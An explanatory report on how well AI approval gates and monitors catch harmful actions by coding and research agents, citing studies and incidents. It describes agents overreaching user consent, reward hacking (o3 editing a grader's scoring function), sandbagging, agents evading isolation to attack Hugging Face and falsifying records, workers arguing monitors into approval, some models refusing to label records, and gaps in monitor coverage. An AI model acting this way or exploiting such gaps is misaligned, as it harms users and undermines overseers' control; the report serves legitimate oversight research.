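Tests and proof checkers don't rely on a model's judgment, so they don't share its misconceptions. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier steps. Either may catch a faulty program that two models have both judged correct.

The anti-missile experiments show that tests can miss faults in many programs. All the programs had passed 200 tests, but 21 of the students' 27 and 21 of the agents' 48 contained faults that appeared only in a million further runs. The researchers could check those runs because they had a trusted program to supply the right answers, but a developer who already had such a program would seldom need to write another.

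Shared errors can also enter through the tests. If a worker misunderstands what the user wants and a monitor with the same misunderstanding writes the tests, the faulty program will pass. A proof has the same weakness, since it establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage in the specification that allowed two ways of calculating an angle, which gave different results in borderline cases. When a request is ambiguous, the monitor may do better to ask the principal what they meant than to consult another model.

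## Do approval gates prevent harmful actions in real use?

An approval gate is meant to save users from being asked about an action, so it usually has to judge for itself whether they would want it. Two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have such gates, called auto mode and Auto-review respectively. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. An AI monitor now makes decisions that many programmers used to make themselves.

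### How auto mode works

When the worker in Claude Code proposes an action, auto mode handles it in up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, along with specific commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let harmful commands skip the gate.
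2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a fast filter. A model answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the model reads the same material again, reasons about it in writing, and makes the final decision.

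When auto mode blocks an action, the worker receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

Both checks see the user's messages and the worker's commands, but not its explanations or tool results, partly so that the worker can't persuade them to approve an action. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the monitor got worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and the worker's framing influences the decision. The monitor caught the most overreach when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

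### How Auto-review works

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files only in certain folders and can't use the network. Most of its actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. To do anything outside it, such as contacting a website, Codex has to request permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages, the worker's visible updates, and its commands and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only commands to look things up, though it rarely does. If it refuses a request, the worker has to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the worker's turn. The user can overrule a refusal for that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too.

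One reason to use a separate agent is that the worker has an incentive to treat a boundary as an obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues also give a practical reason. Developers can more easily test and improve an approval policy when a separate model call applies it. The two companies made opposite choices about what the monitor should see. A false statement in the worker's updates may mislead Codex's reviewer, but the reviewer can also see facts in the tool results that Claude Code's monitor would miss.

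In the April 2026 snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and refused seven. After four of the refusals the worker found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

These figures show that Auto-review avoids many interruptions, but not how much harm it prevents, because nobody reports how many of the seven refused actions or the 713 approved ones were harmful. In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that employees had already approved, but employees who click through prompts would have approved some bad requests too.

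The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as transferring data the user had not meant to share. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the result depends on how closely those cases resemble real ones.

### Danger and consent

Anthropic's March 2026 tests used real actions. Anthropic estimated false alarms by running auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It estimated misses using 52 overreaching actions by the worker that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

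| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning check runs only on actions that the filter has flagged. It reduces false alarms by releasing acceptable actions, but it also releases some harmful ones, and it can't catch anything the filter missed. In 10,000 acceptable actions, false alarms fall from 850 to 40. If one action in 1,000 were overreach (an invented rate), the check would let through about one more harmful action in every 10,000. That may be a good trade when a harmful action would waste an afternoon of work, but not when it could delete a customer database.

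The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could lie outside that range, because the 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the worker tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The monitor identified the force-push but treated the user's request as permission, although tidying a pull request doesn't necessarily involve overwriting anything. In other cases, the monitor treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

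A model trained on a lot of programming text can often recognize a dangerous action, such as a force-push, from the command itself. Consent is harder to judge because it depends on what a particular user meant, and the monitor has only a few words to infer that from. Stricter instructions would make the monitor reject more actions that users only partly authorized, but also more that they did want. Anthropic tried changing the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

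### Paid testers against the gate

How good a gate needs to be depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

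| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the gate stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the gate alone. The testers seem to have been less likely to stop a command if the gate missed it. They stopped 5% of the commands that the gate missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, but the 5% figure is rough because it is based on only six commands.

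The testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gate's performance didn't change with session length.

This is good evidence that a gate works better than a person who approves prompts out of habit, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a person who is paying attention. In real use, Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans that the worker presents before starting, so people evidently do object when a question seems worth their time. Testers who saw only two or three prompts in a session might have done far better than 17%, but the study had no such group.

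The set-up also removed the main advantage a user has over a gate. A programmer who asks for a branch clean-up knows which branches they meant, but a paid tester in an artificial project has no intentions to compare with the command. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study tested whether the gate could detect danger, which it already did well, more than whether it could determine what a user has consented to. The 11% it missed is therefore not a good estimate of how often it lets through an ordinary misunderstanding. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the study for either the testers or the gate.

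Still, most users would not review every action attentively without the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. For people who skip every check, a gate that misses 17% of overreach is clearly an improvement. Anthropic describes the gate as arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

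### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

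Auto mode may well cut serious harm by more than half, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so other differences between the groups could explain some or all of the gap. Engineers who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, and mistakes there do more damage whoever approves them. The users may also have differed in experience or in which model they used as the worker.

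Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include five with serious harm, so the gate makes no difference. If the safety system flags 80 manual sessions and 200 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, almost exactly what Anthropic found. Auto-mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the system more chances to flag something harmless. Longer sessions also leave more time for real harm, which would make the gate look worse than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode, so the size of either effect is unknown.

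Even if auto mode did reduce the harm, the monitor's judgement may not be the only cause. Auto mode also suspends the broad permissions that many users have set up, and that alone would stop some commands from running without review.

Incidents inside Anthropic show what a gate can do. Auto mode stopped a worker that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers, which would have destroyed unfinished training runs on hundreds of processors. It also stopped a worker that tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In both cases the worker then found a safer way or checked with the user. Gates are meant to catch mistakes like these, but a company can list the harm its gate stopped far more easily than the harm it let through.

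In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to redefine the name that points to the user's home folder, so that it could use a temporary folder, and then by an honest mistake deleted the home folder itself. This happened most often when users had turned on full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The sandbox alone might have prevented the damage, so the reports are weak evidence of how well Auto-review works. A fixed rule may be enough to prevent this kind of deletion. Claude Code, for example, normally asks the user before it runs a command that it recognises as removing a critical folder, even in the mode that skips other checks.

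### Ambiguous requests

Outside researchers have concentrated on the gates' known weakness, which is judging whether the user has consented to an action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests written to leave the target or the risk unclear. The requests covered four kinds of routine maintenance work, including deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

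Much of this happened because the monitor never saw the action. A worker that couldn't find the expected command for a task often edited the project's files to get the same effect, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. Among the actions the monitor did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The overall rate follows from

overall miss rate = share never checked + share checked × miss rate of the check

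The increase from 70.3% to 81% implies that about 36% of the harmful actions were never checked, so even a perfect monitor would have missed them. Codex has a similar gap because its reviewer doesn't see anything the worker does inside the sandbox.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of both products and on Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's gate approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's gate also blocked 37% of acceptable actions, and Codex's blocked 10%. Neither gate blocked actions that went too far significantly more often than acceptable ones.

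These results look much worse than the companies' own, but the tasks were far harder. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in the results of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of experiments, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The gate approved deleting someone else's files, and a stranger reading the same request might have approved it too.

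Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state the missing rule, such as which owner's files the worker could delete. They reran the gates on the same recorded actions.

| | Bad actions approved, original request | Bad actions approved, rule stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
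| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which changing the threshold could not achieve. The table also shows that judgements on unclear requests vary between runs. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the bad actions in the original run and 67% of the same actions here.

A more capable monitor didn't make up for the missing rule, because even strong reasoning can't reliably recover a restriction that the user never mentioned. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intention. But when Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's usual reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, the number of bad actions missed rose from 77 to 82, out of 84.

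More facts about the target didn't help by themselves either. In a test that used the same procedure for all the monitors, the average miss rate was 58% without the results of earlier commands and 62% with them. When the request stated the rule, adding those results lowered the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Knowing that a branch belongs to a colleague helps only if the monitor also knows that the user meant their own branches. By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving auto mode some facts about the target, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work that a command could discard.

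Codex's remaining misses had a different cause from the ones Anthropic described in March. Its reviewer detected the lack of consent but gave it little weight. The reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rule stated, it correctly rated 30 bad actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. Its reasons mostly mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

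Stating the rule helped the workers even more than the gates did. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, no worker proposed an action that went too far. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the restriction themselves, or the worker would have to ask about it. It is unknown how often the worker would need to ask, or whether people would soon click through those questions too.

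### Judging a command by its effects

All the tests so far count wrong decisions, but a wrong decision doesn't always lead to harm. The worker may fail at an action that was approved, or reach the same result another way after a block. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether harm had occurred by the end of each task. Its 682 programming tasks each contained a trap, such as a password that the worker might leak. About 40% of the traps were instructions planted in files or tool results, and the rest involved ordinary mistakes or requests that were dangerous in context.

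Without approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode, so the gate may have prevented about a quarter of the harm. This estimate is rough because the worker ran in different software in the two cases, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's own as the monitor. The choice of worker mattered more than the choice of gate. Without approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, the worker in all the other runs.

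Wu and colleagues think gates miss harm because they judge a command by its text, which may not reveal its effects. For example, a programmer might ask the worker to clear out old build files with the command "make clean". A file in the project determines what this command deletes, so it could remove the source code instead of temporary files.

The researchers' own gate, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, records what it changed, and shows a summary to a monitor. The changes stay only if the monitor approves them. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and tells the worker why. When Caper replaced auto mode's monitor inside Claude Code, with the same models, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. In the researchers' software, it fell to 6.7%.

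The difference was far larger on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. A monitor that had to predict the effects from the command and the files named in it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, while one given the actual effects blocked 1.0%.

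Results on the same tasks also give some support for separating the monitor from the worker. Another system showed the worker a summary of its changes after each command and relied on the worker to undo any damage. With that system, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. The worker had much the same evidence as Caper's monitor, but it undid nothing in 36 of the runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper can't undo anything that happens outside its isolated environment, so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command. If it tested a command to delete branches on a shared server, its monitor would see only a failed attempt to contact the server. The monitor would then have to judge the deletion from the command, as auto mode does.

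### What a randomised trial would need

Neither company presents its gate as a guarantee. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and should complement a well-designed sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The companies ran most of the favourable tests themselves, on products they sell, and the independent tests used artificial tasks. Nobody has yet published a trial that randomly assigned real users to work with or without a gate and measured the harm.

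A change of default would be a good opportunity for a randomized experiment. A company could make the gate the default for a random half of its users a few months before the rest. It would then compare users by the mode they were assigned, even if they switched back, because people who switch probably differ from those who don't.

To test whether approval gates prevent harm, researchers would have to check a random sample of all sessions, not only flagged ones. Graders shouldn't know which mode a session used, and they would need to ask users whether they had wanted the action, because the session record often doesn't show this. They should count actual damage rather than blocked commands, since some blocked commands were harmless and a blocked agent may do the same damage another way.

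Serious harm is probably rare, so the trial would have to be large. If harm occurred in one session in 1,000 and the gate halved that rate, the researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each user contributed many sessions. Grading that many sessions would take a lot of work, although an AI grader could do a first pass if people checked a sample of the sessions it marked as harmless.

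The trial should also measure harm per user and per completed task, because a gate changes how people use the worker. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests, and that the mode lets the worker run unattended for longer. If a gate halved the harm per action but people let the worker take three times as many actions, total harm would rise by half.

A comparison with no approval at all is harder to arrange, because a company can hardly remove its users' protection for an experiment. It could instead recruit people who already skip every check and give a random half of them the gate. Another group could keep manual approval but see only the few most important prompts, which would show how much people catch before they start approving out of habit.

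## How well do AI monitors find errors after the fact?

An approval gate usually has to judge an action before its effects are known. A monitor that checks the work afterwards can examine the results, but it can only help repair the damage unless the error hasn't caused any harm yet, like a bug in unmerged code.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its Codex models to review code as well as write it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for merging into a project) a day from outside the company. The reviewer comments on the changes but doesn't block them, and the author decides how to respond.

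Each comment costs the author time, even when it is right. The researchers therefore want the reviewer to make only comments with a high value, which they define as

value = chance the comment is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an author needs ten minutes to check a comment, and the trust lost from a false alarm does as much harm as wasting another five. If the suspected bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is at least 23% sure. If it would take ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A comment about a typo that would waste five minutes isn't worth making even if the reviewer is certain. Developers can change this balance with written instructions, which can ask for only the most critical and certain bugs, every possible issue, or something in between.

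Most earlier automated reviews gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. A change can look correct in that limited view and still break a function elsewhere that relied on the old behaviour. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for review improved its reviews further. Better information also reduced both kinds of error at approval gates, when Yang and colleagues stated the missing rule.

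At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code that people wrote.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how many comments are right, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments on her own old code, then finding after an hour of investigating that the reviewer had been right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to mark the comments found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

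The percentages also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed. Codex's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may share the writer's errors, and a shared error produces no comment to accept or reject. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this. They take the reviewer's similar results on code written by Codex and by people as a sign that it remains effective, but those results could stay the same even if shared errors increased.

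In another, somewhat worrying test, they collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use to find them again. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and reducing its computation lowered its success more on Codex's code. This could be because the reviewer and Codex make the same errors, or because Codex's bugs are subtler. The test can't show what both generations of reviewer miss, since the earlier one had found every bug in it.

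The same test supports the idea that checking code takes less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious known bugs with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms.

A principal would most like to know whether fewer bugs reach users. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but they give no figure and no comparison group. OpenAI was also improving the model that writes the code over the same period, which could also explain the drop. The reviewer could also make people less careful. Trębacz reports that some developers have begun to treat a clean review as verification, although the number of problems that get through doesn't suggest a large effect so far. OpenAI could measure the benefit by withholding the reviewer's comments on a random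 selection of low-risk changes and counting later fixes in both groups.

### Reading the records of finished runs

Many agents produce no pull request, so a monitor can review only the record of the run, which lists the agent's commands, their results and often its written reasoning. To measure how well a monitor finds misbehaviour in these records, researchers need a set of records in which people have already identified it.

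METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a collection of this kind called MALT. It holds 10,919 records of 21 models working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Some records show unprompted reward hacking. In one, the worker had to speed up a program that trains a model. It skipped the training and handed in a link to the original model as if it were the trained one.

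MALT also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR looked for natural examples of sabotage and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. A second model then removed any mention of the instruction from the reasoning.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with newer monitors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best monitors had caught 80% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have got them to do it, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

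In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

METR found that seeing the worker's reasoning helped monitors a lot with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. A hack like o3's is visible in the code, while a half-hearted attempt may look the same as an honest failure. The sandbagging results may be too optimistic, because Claude's reasoning often stated what it was doing ("Make some reasoning errors"), and a model that underperformed without an instruction might not write this down.

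The reward-hacking results may also be too optimistic. METR found many of the examples by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", or by investigating suspicious scores. It was less likely to find subtle hacks with believable scores and no such words, so nobody knows how many of those the monitors would miss.

A 5% false-alarm rate also creates a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a company's 10,000 records contain reward hacking. A monitor that catches all 100 will also flag about 495 acceptable records, so five out of six alarms will be false. At half an hour per alarm, a person would need about 300 hours to check them all. Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

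They consider the same monitors extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. A standard correction from medical statistics shows why false alarms matter less for this purpose:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad records caught − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor catches 80% of bad records, wrongly flags 5% of the others and flags 8% of all records, the share of records that are bad is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 4%. The company can calculate this without finding out which flags are correct, but it needs to know the monitor's error rates on its own records. If the false-alarm rate there is actually 6%, the share of bad records is 2.7%, and if it is 8%, there may be none.

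A judge's errors matter most when the behaviour it looks for is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review 8,600 real records of coding agents. In a public set of 4,990, the judges flagged 1.9% of records, or about 95, as cases where the agent had severely weakened some form of monitoring or review without the user's permission. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate could produce that figure even if there were no real cases. People could read all the flagged records and discard the false alarms, but they would have to read a much larger sample to find the cases that the judges missed.

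### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

An investigator usually has to answer open questions, such as what happened and why. AI monitors seem to be much less reliable at this than at the narrower task of labelling a record as a hack or not.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had to read roughly 1,300 very long records and more than 70,000 messages and files.

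The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. All these agents used about $400,000 of computing credits. According to Hall and Thompson, OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one).

The monitors made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of records. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but a single message or piece of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The monitors also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. So the investigators had the same problem with the monitors' reports as they first had with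 the workers' records.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, a worker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as innocent. The monitor's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another monitor to review the case, it replied that the first account might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Both monitors ran on the same model, so the second repeated the first one's bias.

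GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the monitors were lying, but couldn't rule it out. The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious.

METR believes that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the monitors' errors. But no one had enough time. Without AI, most of the records would realistically have gone unread, and METR believes the investigation would have been completely infeasible.

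### When the worker explains itself

A monitor that reads a whole run also reads the worker's account of it. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on whether that account can change the monitor's verdict. The experiment used 150 borderline decisions about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what to disclose about an AI model before release. In every case the worker had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the written policy, so the monitor should have objected.

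In one of the disclosure cases, the worker wanted to certify a model that had a high enough average score but did poorly for some small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the worker had disclosed it or had an approved fix. When the monitor objected, the worker conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that certifying the model with a disclosure was reasonable and that later testing could deal with the weakness.

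| Set-up | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|
| Worker gives no reply | 0 of 25 |
| Worker replies to the objection | 12% |
| Worker replies, and the monitor has a reminder to stay independent | 4% |

The last two rows count cases in which the monitor first objected and then approved without new evidence from the worker. The monitors usually noticed the problem straight away, but after the worker replied, they reduced the objection to a caveat and approved the decision. The remaining failures under the reminder were all disclosure cases, especially those where the worker could read the monitor's full reasoning and tailor its reply to the unresolved question.

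The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first row has only 25 cases. Even if monitors wrongly approved 11% of such decisions when there was no reply, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong approvals about one time in twenty. The change of verdict within a single case is better evidence, though some monitors might also change their verdicts if simply asked again.

The experiment also couldn't show any benefit from explanations, because every objection in it was correct. In real reviews some objections are mistaken, and the worker may know why. A fair test would include those cases and count how many false alarms the explanations removed. Anthropic decided to hide the worker's explanations from the monitor in Claude Code, but that monitor has to act quickly, while a later review has time to check the worker's claims.

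Strange Loop Canon suggests that in such reviews, a monitor that has objected to a lack of evidence on some point should approve only after the worker supplies the evidence or the monitor explains why the point no longer matters. The post acknowledges that this rule is hard to apply, since a new analysis of old facts can also justify changing a verdict. At a minimum, a developer can save the monitor's verdict from before the worker's reply so that a person can review any changes.

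### Judging research

A monitor checking code can often settle a question by reading another file or running a test. But it may take years to learn whether a research idea is good, so researchers usually have to test a monitor on research ideas by comparing its judgement with that of experts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

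The top-scoring model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers is 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the results don't establish which model is best. But they suggest that models can become much more capable in general without getting better at this task.

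The experts also found the task difficult. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, and it reached 77% because Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases. The models performed poorly even on these cases.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but a monitor would often have to choose between two ways of tackling one problem.

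Other recent comparisons are more favourable. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best models' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

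The figures in *IdeaScientist* flatter the models slightly, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. A third expert who agreed with each of the other two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation with their average of

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

So the models were probably a little worse than another expert would have been, though not by much.

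The ideas in both of these studies came from several systems, so their quality may have varied more than in TASTE, where one model wrote everything. A judge can score well on a varied set by recognising the obviously weak ideas. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on every quality they scored except soundness, which was also the hardest for the experts to agree on. A monitor needs to judge soundness above all, because a proposal can be new and important and still rest on a mistake.

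*rTaste* (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments rather than predict experts' opinions. Each model received a recent paper on language processing along with its code, proposed five inexpensive experiments, forecast their results and ranked them. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the plans, did about as well as the agent that had searched and read further. The paper also found no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked first was better than the one it wrote first. Having several agents work as a research team didn't measurably improve the proposals on average. Extra material helped the code reviewer because the answer was somewhere in the repository, but the result of an experiment that nobody has run may not be written down anywhere.

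### Coverage and delay

A monitor can find errors only in the runs it reads. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Even when the monitor reads a run and flags it, somebody still has to act on the alarm. The overall result depends on every step:

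share of bad runs that someone acts on = share monitored × share flagged × share that reaches a person × share that the person escalates

Multiplying invented figures of 90%, 80%, 80% and 90% gives about 52%. A company that published only the 80% for flagging would make its monitoring look much better than it is.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that outsiders can't currently tell how well monitoring works overall at either Anthropic or OpenAI, the only two companies it identifies as having published anything about it. Both test their monitors with invented records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how many of these its monitors flag, but later filters can discard a flagged record before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches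 subtle errors if employees notice only the obvious ones.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of their models' outputs that they monitor, the share of invented records that the filters pass on to a person, the share of those that the person escalates, and the time between a harmful action and its detection. It also recommends that the invented records resemble real cases, because results on unrealistic ones mean little. GovAI is mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage by a company's own agents, but the same disclosures would be just as informative about honest mistakes and overreach if companies added examples of those to their tests.

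Companies have also searched old records for problems they missed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 items. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further search, in which automated monitors checked records of recent internal evaluations. Within the company's own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, but it did find faulty settings that models had used.

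The harm from detecting an error late depends on whether the error can happen again. If an agent makes the same mistake five times a day, a monitor that reports it after one day limits the damage to about five cases, while a two-month delay allows about 300. For a single mistake, the delay matters if the damage spreads or becomes harder to repair.

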